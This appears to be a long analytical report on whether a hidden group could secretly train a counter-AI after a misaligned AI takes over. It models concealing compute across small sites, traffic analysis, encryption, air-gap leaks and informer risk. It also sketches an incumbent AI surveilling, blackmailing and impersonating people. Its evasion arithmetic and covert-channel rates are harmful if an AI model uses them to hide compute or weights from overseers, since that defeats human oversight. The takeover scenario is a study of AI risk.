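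Suppose inspectors visit k of N possible hosts at random, and a visit to the right host uncovers the island with probability d. The chance of finding any particular island is then dk/N, and the chance that all S islands escape is (1 − dk/N)^S. Setting this to 5 percent gives the number of visits needed for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one:

k = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/S)) / d

With 131 islands and inspectors who never miss, k is about 2.3 percent of the hosts. That is 5,300 visits, or roughly 2,650 a year for two years. Parshall's results for three sizes of island, assuming perfect inspections and enough memory at every site, are:

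| Training run | 16-chip islands | Visits per year | 128-chip islands | Visits per year | 2,048-chip islands | Visits per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 | 24,112 | 2 | 8,239 | 1 | 329 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 131 | 2,649 | 18 | 1,627 | 1 | 329 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,313 | 267 | 174 | 181 | 12 | 77 |

Larger runs are easier to catch because they are split among more islands, and the inspectors need to find only one. For the same reason, splitting helps a small project much more than a large one. Dividing a 10²⁶ run into 131 islands instead of keeping it at one site makes the inspectors' work only eight times harder.

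Several of Parshall's assumptions favour the inspectors. He assumes in the table that they know how big the islands are. If they don't, they need about 40,000 visits a year for a 10²⁵ run and 6,700 for a 10²⁶ run. If half of their visits fail, most of the numbers in the table double. Parshall also leaves out islands that generate their own power and covers only the United States, so a worldwide search would involve many more hosts. Another assumption favours the group doing the training. If it had to train in 16-bit numbers, it would need about twice as many islands as the table shows and would be easier to catch.

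A group that only wanted to run a saved model would need just one island. By the same formula, inspectors would have to visit 95 percent of the hosts, or about 112,000 a year, to have a 95 percent chance of finding it. That is nearly four times as many inspections as OSHA makes.

### The British Columbia case

British Columbia came close to a real test of this kind of search when cannabis growers there were stealing electricity to light their plants. The provincial utility, BC Hydro, estimated the theft at 500 gigawatt-hours a year in 2006 and 850 by the early 2010s. According to police files, raided sites that stole power had about 36 lamps each, typically of 1,000 watts. From these files, Parshall estimates that the lighting at each site averaged 20 to 32 kilowatts, about the same as a 16-chip island. At its peak, the theft would then have involved 3,000 to 4,800 sites, or 1,200 to 1,700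 if ventilation and cooling added to each site's load.

At first BC Hydro caught few of the sites stealing power. From 2006 to 2010 it recorded between 430 and 594 thefts a year, perhaps a tenth of the sites involved. It then gave its customers smart meters and analysed the readings for signs of theft. In late 2014 it also began connecting measuring points on its own lines, eventually about 9,000, to compare the electricity entering each line with the amount customers' meters recorded. Any gap beyond normal losses suggested theft, and crews went to look for it. BC Hydro says its smart-meter programme reduced theft by more than 80 percent, although an opposition politician disputed its figures at the time.

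So a utility with a reason to look can deal with thousands of hidden loads the size of an island. But comparing lines with meters explains little of this success, because theft had been falling since 2012. The comparison also detects only electricity that nobody pays for. An island that paid its own bill would show up on its meter instead, and one behind a host's meter wouldn't show up in either place. Even after an 80 percent cut, the remaining theft could have powered 600 to 960 sites of the original size. The case is strong evidence against bare islands but almost no evidence about cloaked ones.

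### How small risks add up

If each of S islands has an independent chance p of being discovered during the run, the chance that none is discovered is (1 − p)^S.

| Chance of discovery per island | 13 islands | 131 islands | 298 islands | 1,313 islands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% escape | 88% | 74% | 27% |
| 1% | 88% | 27% | 5% | almost none |
| 5% | 51% | 0.1% | almost none | almost none |

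For an even chance of keeping all 131 islands hidden, each island's risk of discovery over the whole run has to stay below about 0.5 percent. A single large facility would have the same chance with a risk of 50 percent. Splitting a project into 131 parts therefore makes it easier to hide only if each part is about a hundred times less likely to be discovered than a single facility would be.

BC Hydro's early record suggests how hard it would be for every island to survive. If each island faced the growers' 10 percent annual risk, 13 islands would all survive two years only about 6 percent of the time, and 131 would have practically no chance. An island with a willing host and a paid power bill should be safer than a grower stealing power, but it would have to be far safer for all the islands to be likely to survive.

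A shorter run wouldn't help much either. To finish in six months instead of two years, the group would need at least four times as many islands, each exposed for a quarter of the time. Total exposure, measured in island-years, would be the same or slightly higher, because splitting the training among more islands wastes more computing.

In practice the risks are not independent. If all the islands used the same supplier or disguise, it might fail at every site or at none. That raises the chance that every island escapes detection, but it also means that one discovery could lead to many others. Rahman expects inspectors to find evidence of the wider operation at a single site, and an incumbent could start looking for more sites without proof.

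The people needed to run the sites also raise the risk of discovery. Parshall estimates that each 16-chip island needs about one visit a year from a technician, so one or two people could in theory maintain 131 islands close together. But those islands would draw 3.4 megawatts from one part of the grid, as much as 2,800 households. Spreading them out would weaken that signal but require more technicians. Every site also needs a host, an electrician and an internet connection, and anyone involved could report it. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes and a chip registry with location checks as highly effective against non-state groups, partly because a split training run needs more people and chips than a central one.

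### The outcome at each level of surveillance

Under remote surveillance, satellites would be little help in finding 26-kilowatt sites. If the incumbent could get electricity bills, they might expose bare islands but not cloaked ones. A 10²⁵ FLOP run on one or two dozen islands would probably escape physical detection, and its purchases, data links and people would be more likely to expose it. Yet a single 400-chip building would also be hard to pick out from above, so splitting a project of this size gains little. At 10²⁶ FLOP, a single building has perhaps an even chance of staying hidden. Splitting the run into 131 to 298 tiny islands, let alone Rahman's 4,706, would probably make the odds worse, because it would involve so many hosts and installers. A few medium-sized islands might do somewhat better.

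Under intrusive surveillance, the incumbent could read the meters, which would expose bare islands within months. Cloaked islands would last longer. If the incumbent made only as many inspections in the United States as OSHA does, it would visit about a quarter of the possible hosts in two years. The chance that thirteen islands all escaped detection would then be 2 percent, or 17 percent if inspectors missed the island on half their visits. A single island running a saved model would have about a 74 percent chance of escaping, but an incumbent with enough inspectors could visit every host.

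The AI in power could also run experiments that a human regulator would hesitate to try. Parshall says engineers in Dagestan, in southern Russia, cut the internet in two villages without warning to look for illegal cryptocurrency mines. Electricity demand fell by 3.2 megawatts, equivalent to about 900 machines. The test might work less well on training islands, which can keep computing between exchanges.

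Under embedded surveillance, drawing power through a host's meter would no longer hide an island well. An incumbent that ran the factory as well as the power company would know how much power every machine there should use and could trace the extra 26 kilowatts. Islands could survive only in places the incumbent didn't control, with their own electricity. A split run would need one such place for every island, rather than the one a single facility would need, and a way to send data between them.

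## Communicating and gathering data under network surveillance

A training run split across several sites has to send data between them, and that traffic could expose it. In the Covenant-72B run, participants exchanged updates after every 20 minutes of computing. If an uncompressed update takes four bytes per weight, each site sent about 2 gigabytes of compressed data per round, or roughly 4 terabytes a month. An average American household uses about 0.7 terabytes a month, mostly for downloads, according to the broadband analytics company OpenVault. Encryption would hide what the sites were sending, but an observer could still see twenty buildings sending large bursts of data at the same time every 21 minutes for months.

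### What traffic reveals without its contents

Traffic analysis means studying who communicates with whom, when, from where and how much, without reading the messages. *Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata* (Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell, 2016) used call and text records from more than 800 volunteers. Within three weeks, one volunteer had called a hardware shop, locksmiths, a hydroponics supplier and a shop selling cannabis accessories. The records alone were enough to guess what the calls were about. A group secretly building an AI would leave a similar pattern if it called an electrician, a chiller supplier and a dealer in used servers.

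Location records are just as revealing. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye et al., 2013) examined 15 months of phone locations for 1.5 million people and found that four points in time and space were enough to single out 95 percent of them. An observer who knows where someone was at a few particular times can therefore often identify that person's phone, even if it is registered under another name.

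The size and timing of encrypted data packets can reveal what a conversation is about. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) used only these two features to analyse encrypted conversations with 28 language models. It searched for conversations on a single topic, such as money laundering, among 10,000 times as many unrelated ones. For many of the models, the software raised no false alarms, though it identified only 5 to 20 percent of the conversations on that topic.

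People who stop communicating can attract attention too. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. An AI researcher who suddenly stopped publishing might stand out in the same way. This clue would be weaker if the incumbent had already suppressed human AI research, because most researchers would then have stopped at the same time.

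### The cost of analysing everything

Security services have long been able to collect more data than their staff could examine. *Espionage in Our AI Future*, a 2026 article in the CIA's journal, describes how AI removes this limit. Following a trained intelligence officer used to take several teams with vehicles and long waits. Cameras and small drones can now do much of that work, and AI can search the recordings for suspicious patterns. Because the recordings last, investigators can discover an unnoticed meeting years later, once one of the participants becomes a suspect. Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen (2025), in *Emergent Intelligence*, likewise expect AI to become much better at combining large and varied datasets.

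An incumbent AI could have enough computing power to read nearly everything people say and write. Suppose eight billion people each speak and write 20,000 tokens a day, and a model like Qwen3-235B, with 22 billion active weights, processes it all. At two operations per active weight for each token, this takes 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day, which about 200,000 H100s could supply, or 1 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. The incumbent would be limited by what its microphones and networks could pick up rather than by the computing power needed to analyse it.

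The CIA journal article also points out that people drop paper cups in every city every day, and it is unclear how any system, including an AI, could distinguish an ordinary litterer from a spy leaving a message. A security service can't investigate every cup, only those dropped by people it already suspects. Mass surveillance is therefore much more effective against people already on a watchlist. This puts the group at a disadvantage, because anyone who has trained a large AI model would probably be on the incumbent's watchlist from the start.

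The article explicitly considers a loss of control over AI. It predicts that phones and email would be compromised but that old espionage methods that use no electronics would still work. Its account of cameras and drones gives some reason to doubt that these methods would work, since it rules out secret meetings anywhere within a camera's view. In-person contact is also slow, so a courier can carry a disk full of data but can't replace a link that the islands need every 20 minutes.

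### Encryption in December 2026

Internet encryption usually combines two kinds of algorithm. Public-key algorithms, such as RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, let two computers agree on a secret key over a connection that others can monitor. A faster cipher, such as AES, then uses that key to encrypt the messages. An eavesdropper who breaks the public-key step gets the key and can read the messages.

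On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so more careful programming can't remove them. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US post-quantum standards, newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies still brought forward their own switch to the new standards by several years, to the first half of 2027.

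Other reactions give a rough idea of how serious the discovery is. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who advised people after a briefing to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) quotes a joint statement by US agencies that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". It also connects the government's warning with separate work by Anthropic on lattices, the mathematics behind two of the new standards, but the companies say the newly announced weaknesses are unrelated to that work.

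The lattice results are less alarming for now. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the new attack needs a large quantum computer, and that against the current standards it takes far more computation than older attacks that were already impractical. But the group expects the attack to improve. A few months earlier, Anthropic had used its Claude Mythos Preview to weaken a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and attack a shortened version of AES, though neither result affected any system in use.

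Encryption therefore still protects most messages, but the group couldn't count on it throughout a two-year project. An incumbent would probably be better at this kind of mathematics than the models that made these discoveries, and it would have no reason to warn anyone about the weaknesses it found. The US National Security Agency warns that adversaries already collect encrypted data to decrypt later, so an incumbent might also be able to read what the group's members wrote to each other years before the takeover.

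A one-time pad combines a message with a random key of the same length that is used only once. Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that an eavesdropper who intercepts the result can learn nothing about the message except its length, so no mathematical discovery or amount of computing power can break the encryption. But the two sides have to share the key securely beforehand, and anyone watching can still see that they are communicating.

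### Breaking into the computers

An eavesdropper who can get into the computer at either end doesn't need to break the cipher, because the messages are readable there. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) provides the best recent evidence of how well AI can break into computers. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security controls. Earlier test networks contained a weak path for models to find, but the institute planted none in this one.

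In the UK's hardest cyber test, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network without human help on all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so on all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models devised experiments and built their own tools, which the institute running the test had not seen in its earlier networks. No model had completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April.

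The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the model's safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The first two differences matter much less here, because an incumbent would have no safeguards to switch off and a small group in hiding could hardly keep a professional security team working day and night. The head start matters more, because the incumbent would first have to find a way in.

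Well-protected systems may still resist attack. The security company Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets. It succeeded at evasion 52 percent of the time, hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But both tests used models from 2026, and an incumbent that had taken over the world would presumably be more capable. Any computer the group connected to a network would be at serious risk once the incumbent took an interest in it.

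### What still has to cross an air gap

An air gap, the physical separation of a computer system from all outside networks, removes the easiest way for the AI in power to get in. It also rules out splitting a training run among several sites, so the group would have to choose between a single isolated site and many small ones that depend on a network.

Even an isolated site has to bring in data and software, and people have to come and go. Hardware also breaks. A site with 4,000 chips would have about 1,400 unexpected interruptions in two years at the rate Meta recorded when training Llama 3, and a site with 400 chips would have about 140. A restart fixes many faults, but others need new parts. The finished counter-AI, or at least its advice, also has to leave the site eventually to affect anything outside it.

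Supplies brought to an offline site can carry malware. The Stuxnet worm, which most researchers attribute to the United States and Israel, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, where the control computers had no internet connection. It could spread on USB drives, and *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) traced its early infections to five organisations with a presence in Iran. A recruited spy may also have helped to get it into the plant. Once there, the worm changed the centrifuges' speed while showing the operators normal readings. A group training an AI would have similar trouble noticing sabotage by malware or tampered chips.

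Stuxnet's makers knew where the plant was and what equipment it used. An incumbent AI might be able to find an unknown site without this information. Stuxnet spread to roughly 100,000 computers and did no damage on those without the right equipment. An incumbent that supplied the world's software could distribute a similar program and wait for it to reach a machine that was training an AI.

The hunt for Osama bin Laden shows how people can give away a site that has no network connection. His compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, had neither telephone nor internet service, and he communicated through couriers. US intelligence officers learned one courier's identity and followed him to the compound in 2010. They found it odd that a property worth about $1 million had no phone or internet connection. Bin Laden had lived there for more than five years before the raid in May 2011, so avoiding electronic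 communication did protect him for a long time. But he needed little more than food and a few messengers, while a training site needs power, parts and technicians. The Americans also had no AI to search years of stored recordings.

### How quickly secrets can leak

Malware on a computer with no network connection can sometimes still send information out. Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University have demonstrated many ways to do this. In one, malware varied the speed of the computer's fans so that a nearby phone could pick up the sound, at up to 900 bits an hour. In another, it sent up to 1,000 bits a second through the power cables. The malware must first be installed on the computer, and a receiver must be close by or attached to the wiring.

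The time a leak takes is the amount of data divided by the rate. A model with 70 billion weights at one byte each is 560 billion bits, which would take about three and a half years to copy at 5 kilobits a second. AI companies can use the same arithmetic to protect their models from theft by limiting how fast data can leave a building.

| What leaks | Size | At 5 kilobits a second | At 900 bits an hour |
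|---|---|---|---|
| A location anywhere on Earth, to within about 10 metres | 43 bits | less than 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes |
| A page of text | 24,000 bits | 5 seconds | 27 hours |
| A model with 70 billion weights | 5.6 × 10¹¹ bits | 3.5 years | 71,000 years |
| A model with a trillion weights | 8 × 10¹² bits | 51 years | 1 million years |

If data leaked only slowly, the group could therefore keep its weights private, so the incumbent couldn't study the counter-AI in advance. But even a slow leak could expose the more important secret, that the project exists, because 43 bits are enough to reveal its location.

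### Training data

Data is probably the easiest of the project's needs to store in advance. FineWeb, a public collection of web text from the company Hugging Face, contained 15 trillion tokens when it came out in 2024, about as many as Moonshot used to pretrain Kimi K2, the predecessor of Kimi K2.5. It took up 44 terabytes, which would fit on two of the largest hard drives. A group that started from saved weights would not need pretraining data.

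Downloading such a collection after the takeover would be much riskier. At 100 megabits a second, FineWeb takes 41 days to download and uses as much data as an average American household does in about five years. The incumbent could also find out who had requested it without checking every household, because only a few organisations host collections of this size and their logs record each request. Before a takeover, the same download would be unremarkable, since universities and companies download such collections all the time.

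Collecting new text from the web would be even more conspicuous. Common Crawl, the non-profit whose archive FineWeb draws on, gathers more than two billion pages in a typical crawl. The group's software would have to visit millions of websites, and each could record the visit. An incumbent AI that controlled those sites could also send the group deliberately contaminated data.

Stored data may be enough for general skills, but it would not cover events after the takeover, software the incumbent had written since, or how the incumbent behaves. The counter-AI might need all of this information. The group could collect some of it in small amounts and give it to a finished model to read, which would take far less data than training.

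Material for post-training is harder to get. Developers pay specialists to write examples and design tasks, and the companies that sell this work keep records of their customers. A hidden group could instead generate examples with a saved model. Producing a trillion tokens with Qwen3-235B takes about 4 × 10²² FLOP, which three to four H100s could perform in a year if they ran as efficiently as they do in training. Chips are less efficient when generating text, so a few dozen might be more realistic. Generating examples needs no network connection, but a model's output contains no new facts and may repeat its mistakes. These problems are smallest in mathematics and programming, because software can check many of the answers.

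### What each level of surveillance would catch

Under remote surveillance, splitting the training run across sites is less attractive because it creates network traffic between them. An incumbent looking for synchronised bursts of data would probably find even a 10²⁵ FLOP run on a dozen or more islands within the two years. A single air-gapped site with stored data would create almost no traffic, so network surveillance alone probably wouldn't find it. The staff would be easier to trace than the computers, because the incumbent could track their phones, payments and journeys, and would know which of them had worked in AI.

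Intrusive surveillance makes each of these leads more dangerous. The incumbent could question a suspect, examine their devices and visit every place in their location history. An air gap does not protect a computer from an inspector who can walk in. A handful of people running a saved model might avoid suspicion for two years, but a project that needed regular deliveries and dozens of staff probably would not.

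Under embedded surveillance, encryption would give little protection, because the incumbent's software would handle every message before encryption and after decryption. Phones and cameras would also record many in-person conversations. The group could work only in places without the incumbent's devices, using equipment, software and data from before the takeover. Every spare part or new recruit would have to come from areas the incumbent was watching.

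## Recruiting people and the risk of informers

Every person who joins the project could reveal it by informing the incumbent AI, talking carelessly or disappearing from view. The group therefore wants as few members as possible, but it still needs enough people to build and run a computing site and train an AI there.

### How many people the project needs

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). Most of them built and ran factories. A group that already has its chips needs far fewer people. DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model credits around 200 people, which gives some idea of the size of a capable research team.

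The following estimates are guesses and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. They are for a project in which people do all the work, and they include anyone who sees enough to give the project away, even if that person doesn't know its purpose.

| Project | Researchers and engineers | Builders, technicians and guards | Suppliers and hosts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running a saved model on 16 chips | 2–5 | 1–3 | 1–2 | 4–10 |
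| Post-training on up to 400 chips | 10–30 | 10–20 | 5–10 | 25–60 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP at one 4,000-chip site | 50–150 | 50–150 | 20–50 | 120–350 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP on 131 islands | 50–150 | 20–50 | 130–260 | 200–460 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP on 40,000 chips | 100–300 | 500–1,500 | 100–200 | 700–2,000 |

Construction workers make up most of the last row. Hosts make the islands more exposed than a single site of the same capacity. Compartmentalisation, giving each worker only the information their task requires, would limit what any one informer could reveal, but it also slows research. A supplier who believes the transformers are for a cold store can't knowingly betray an AI project, but can still mention the delivery to someone.

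### How far AI could replace human staff

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents at Anthropic wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, a job mathematicians had expected to take years. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, gave them occasional instructions about priorities. The agents proved 29,500 intermediate theorems and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Their first attempts failed because they lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to a platform with a shared map of which theorems depended on which, so each agent could see what to prove next.

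This amount of AI labour takes little hardware. The agents produced about six billion tokens. A saved model like Qwen3-235B would need about 2.6 × 10²⁰ operations to write that many, and sixteen H100s could perform them in about five days, even at a tenth of their efficiency in training. Reading would take more operations, and the saved model would be weaker than Anthropic's.

However, proofs suit AI workers unusually well. Lean rejects any faulty step, but nobody has a program that can check whether a newly trained AI is trustworthy. The agents were also following a proof that people had already found.

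Training an AI also takes judgement about which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this judgement on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each participant designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments on one H100 for up to 40 hours of computing. The human participants were 24 experts, at least two per task, who had to plan without AI help. Compared with the best human attempt on each task, Claude Opus 5.5 was on average 2.3 times as efficient with computing (95 percent range 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much.

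A hidden group would have to use open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones by about three to seven months. On TasteVal, the efficiency of leading models has doubled every three months since December 2025. At that rate, a model three months behind Opus 5.5 would be slightly more efficient than the best expert, and one seven months behind would be about half as efficient as that expert. Either could replace much of a research team. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked answers, and they gave participants the problem to solve.

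AI seems to be worse at judging which safety research is worth doing. Anthropic tested models on 92 pairs of research proposals, asking them to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced safety researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that other researchers agree with these preferences 77 percent of the time. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. A group that relied on AI workers might therefore improve the counter-AI's abilities quickly but make much slower progress on its safety.

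The AI workers must be trustworthy too. A saved model might have the same fault that made the incumbent misaligned, especially if the same company trained both. The model would also see more of the project than any human member. An air gap would stop it from reporting to the incumbent but not from sabotaging the counter-AI. Jaffe and Sherburn checked every run for cheating and found none in the final submissions of the newest leading models, but a model that cheats for a better score is probably much easier to catch than one that hides its sabotage. The group could have models from different developers check one another's work, but this would help only if the models didn't share a fault.

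With good AI workers, a 4,000-chip project might need 10 to 30 researchers and engineers instead of 50 to 150. It would still need 80 to 230 people in total, because software agents can't wire a transformer, replace a failed chip or guard a door.

### Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project shows how badly a well-protected project can misjudge its own secrecy. The FBI checked the background of everyone who worked on it. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) reports from the declassified official history that security officers investigated about 100 suspected cases of espionage and more than 1,500 leaks. The officers even traced a series of sermons about uranium-235 to a Bible college's pamphlet. In 1944 the project's internal history wrongly concluded that these efforts had kept any substantial information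 from reaching foreign spies, as Aftergood (2014) pointed out.

The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Espionage* (2014) describes the main Soviet sources. Three of them knew about implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb by squeezing its core with explosives.

| Spy | Position | What he passed on | Motive | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Physicist in the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos | Detailed information about the bomb | Communist who had fled Nazi Germany | Intercepted messages in 1949; confessed in January 1950 |
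| Theodore Hall | Junior physicist at Los Alamos | The basic science of the implosion bomb and a report on the scientists | Thought an American nuclear monopoly dangerous | Intercepted messages, made public in 1995; never charged |
| David Greenglass | Army machinist at Los Alamos, making moulds for the explosives | A sketch and twelve pages of notes | Communist, recruited by his brother-in-law | Arrested in June 1950 |
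| George Koval | Health physics officer at Oak Ridge, later posted to Dayton | Information on Oak Ridge's plants and on the device that starts the chain reaction | Trained Soviet intelligence officer | Left the US in 1948; Russia honoured him publicly in 2007 |

Hall volunteered, walking into the Communist Party's New York office at the age of 18 or 19. Greenglass's family recruited him, and Soviet military intelligence had sent Koval to America before the Manhattan Project existed. All but Koval acted mainly from political conviction. Vetting stopped none of them, even though Fuchs had joined the German Communist Party in 1930 and Greenglass had joined the Young Communist League the year before the army assigned him to the project.

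The Americans learned of most of this through Venona, a programme to decipher Soviet cables. The Soviets had encrypted the cables with one-time pads but reused some of the keys, a mistake that American code-breakers exploited from 1946. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, they linked Fuchs in August 1949 to messages sent in 1944. After confessing, Fuchs identified his courier, Harry Gold, from a photograph. Gold implicated Greenglass, whose arrest led investigators to Julius and Ethel Rosenberg. Julius was arrested about eight weeks after Fuchs identified Gold.

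A fourth Los Alamos spy stayed unknown to the public until 2019, when *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) identified him as Oscar Seborer, an army technician from a communist family. In 1949 the commander of the navy laboratory where Seborer then worked wanted him removed as a security risk, but a review board overruled the commander three weeks later. Seborer had already defected to the Soviet bloc when the FBI got its first clue that he was a spy. In 1954 an informant heard a Canadian communist official ask a lawyer how to spell Seborer.

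That informant, Jack Childs, is perhaps a closer parallel to what the group would face. He and his brother Morris were trusted American communists whom the FBI had recruited in 1952. The party's leader gave them one of its most sensitive jobs, restoring its secret contact with Moscow, and they reported on the party's leadership until 1980. The party was a committed group under heavy police pressure, much as the builders of a counter-AI would be.

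Security officers did catch some spies early. Klehr and Haynes's *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* describes how the FBI and army intelligence identified Clarence Hiskey, a chemist on the Manhattan Project, years before the public heard of the other spies. But Moscow had detailed information about the bomb by 1945, and the Americans took four years to discover its most important source. The people running a hidden AI project could similarly work for its full two years without realising that the incumbent knew about it. The Soviet Union could use what it learned to build its own bomb, while the incumbent could raid the site, or leave it running and corrupt the counter-AI.

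### Bletchley Park

Bletchley Park, the British code-breaking centre, seems to show that thousands of people can keep a secret. About 9,000 people worked there by the end of the war. They read German messages enciphered with the Enigma machine, and Germany didn't find out during the war. Hardly any of them spoke about the work publicly until Frederick Winterbotham's *The Ultra Secret* appeared in 1974.

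Yet the Soviet Union knew about the work while it was going on. John Cairncross, a Soviet agent who worked at Bletchley in 1942 and 1943, passed it deciphered German messages. He came under suspicion in 1951 and confessed in 1964. The staff's silence kept the secret from newspapers, neighbours and an enemy with no agents among them, but not from the Soviet Union. The group has to hide from an incumbent that is actively looking for informers, so the Soviet success is a better guide to its chances than the secrecy the staff maintained elsewhere.

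### Grimes's model of leaks

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how long a group can keep a secret. The physicist wanted to show that supposed conspiracies such as a faked moon landing would have collapsed long ago. If N people know a secret and each has a chance p of revealing it in any year, the chance L that it has come out after t years is

L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

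Grimes estimated p from three exposed scandals, assuming that each had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out. The internet surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed and the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left men with syphilis untreated, each gave 0.0004 percent a year. The FBI's use of unsound forensic evidence gave 0.0245 percent.

The formula has an odd limit. Because φ is calculated as a probability, it can't exceed 1, so even a conspiracy of a million people would have a 14 percent chance of surviving two years. It is simpler to multiply together everyone's chance of keeping quiet, which makes the chance of complete silence

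(1 − p)^(N × t).

If each person has a 0.1 percent chance of talking in a given year, the probability that 200 people all stay silent for two years is 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or 67 percent. For 2,000 people, it is 2 percent. Grimes's own formula gives 70 and 18 percent, so the two calculations differ seriously only for large groups.

| Yearly risk per person | 10 people | 50 people | 200 people | 2,000 people |
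|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025% | 99.5% stay silent | 98% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 67% | 2% |
| 0.5% | 90% | 61% | 13% | almost none |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 2% | almost none |
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% | almost none | almost none |

nmrqip (2016) soon pointed out a different mistake in a comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*. When the number of conspirators shrank, some of Grimes's curves showed the chance that the conspiracy had already been exposed falling over time, which is impossible. Grimes (2016) replaced the affected equations in *Correction*, and the results for groups of constant size did not change. Other commenters objected that three cases, one of which gave a risk about sixty times higher than the others, were too few to support any general value of p.

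In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), the philosopher Kurtis Hagen argues that Grimes's sample of exposed conspiracies makes secrets look harder to keep than they are, because nobody can count the conspiracies that were never exposed. Hagen also objects that Grimes counted the entire staff of large institutions as conspirators, which makes secrets look easier to keep. For the FBI case, Grimes used 500 people, but only 28 were analysts in the hair-comparison work at the centre of the scandal. Putting 28 into the same calculation raises the estimated yearly risk of exposure per person from 0.0245 percent to about 0.4 percent.

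Hagen points out that a conspiracy needs to stay secret only until it achieves its aim, and the group needs about two years rather than decades. Hagen also observes that leaks often fail to expose a conspiracy because the public dismisses them as rumours. This would protect the group less, because an incumbent AI could investigate every rumour and would not have to convince anyone else.

The Manhattan Project offers a rough check on the 0.1 percent figure. Los Alamos employed a few thousand people for about two years and had four known spies. If the staff numbered 3,000 to 6,000, that is 0.03 to 0.07 percent per person per year. Careless talk was much more common, with 1,500 leak cases among 129,000 people over two to three years, or roughly 0.4 to 0.6 percent per person per year. Most of these leaks did no harm because no enemy was listening. If the incumbent AI could overhear ordinary conversation,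 0.5 percent might be a better estimate than 0.1, and a group of 200 would have only a 13 percent chance of staying hidden for two years.

### When the recruiter is an AI

All these rates come from people whom nobody was trying to turn into informers, or whom a few human spies had to approach carefully. AI Frontiers reports that the largest cyber-espionage organisations have more than 1,000 staff. An incumbent AI could assign a separate copy of itself to everyone who had ever worked in AI, learn what each person wanted or feared, and keep talking to them for years.

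*Espionage in Our AI Future* says that leading models already rival people at persuasion in limited settings, and predicts that they will improve further when they can tailor an argument to a person's beliefs and personality, as a good intelligence officer does. The incumbent would often know these from years of messages and purchases, which would also supply material for blackmail. Threatening a suspect requires finding one first, but the incumbent could also offer a public reward and wait for informers to come forward. Spy agencies struggle with volunteers because most are cranks or inventing stories, and the article suggests letting an AI interview them first. The incumbent could check a million false tips to find one that was true.

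Impersonation would make recruitment dangerous for the group. The incumbent could use a cloned voice to ask a member where to bring a spare part, or create a false resistance movement to attract the people the group wanted to recruit. In the 1920s, the Soviet secret police invented a monarchist underground, known as the Trust, that deceived Russian exiles for years and lured the British agent Sidney Reilly to his capture in 1925. Meeting in person would offer some protection against faked voices, but the incumbent could still send a human helper.

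An incumbent with intrusive powers could question people. The CIA journal article cites a system that told liars from truth-tellers with 98 percent accuracy in a laboratory, and predicts lower accuracy elsewhere. Even at 98 percent, questioning a million people to find 200 conspirators would wrongly flag about 20,000, but the incumbent could investigate everyone flagged, one by one. Under embedded surveillance, it might not need to question anyone, since it could listen to conspirators talking at home.

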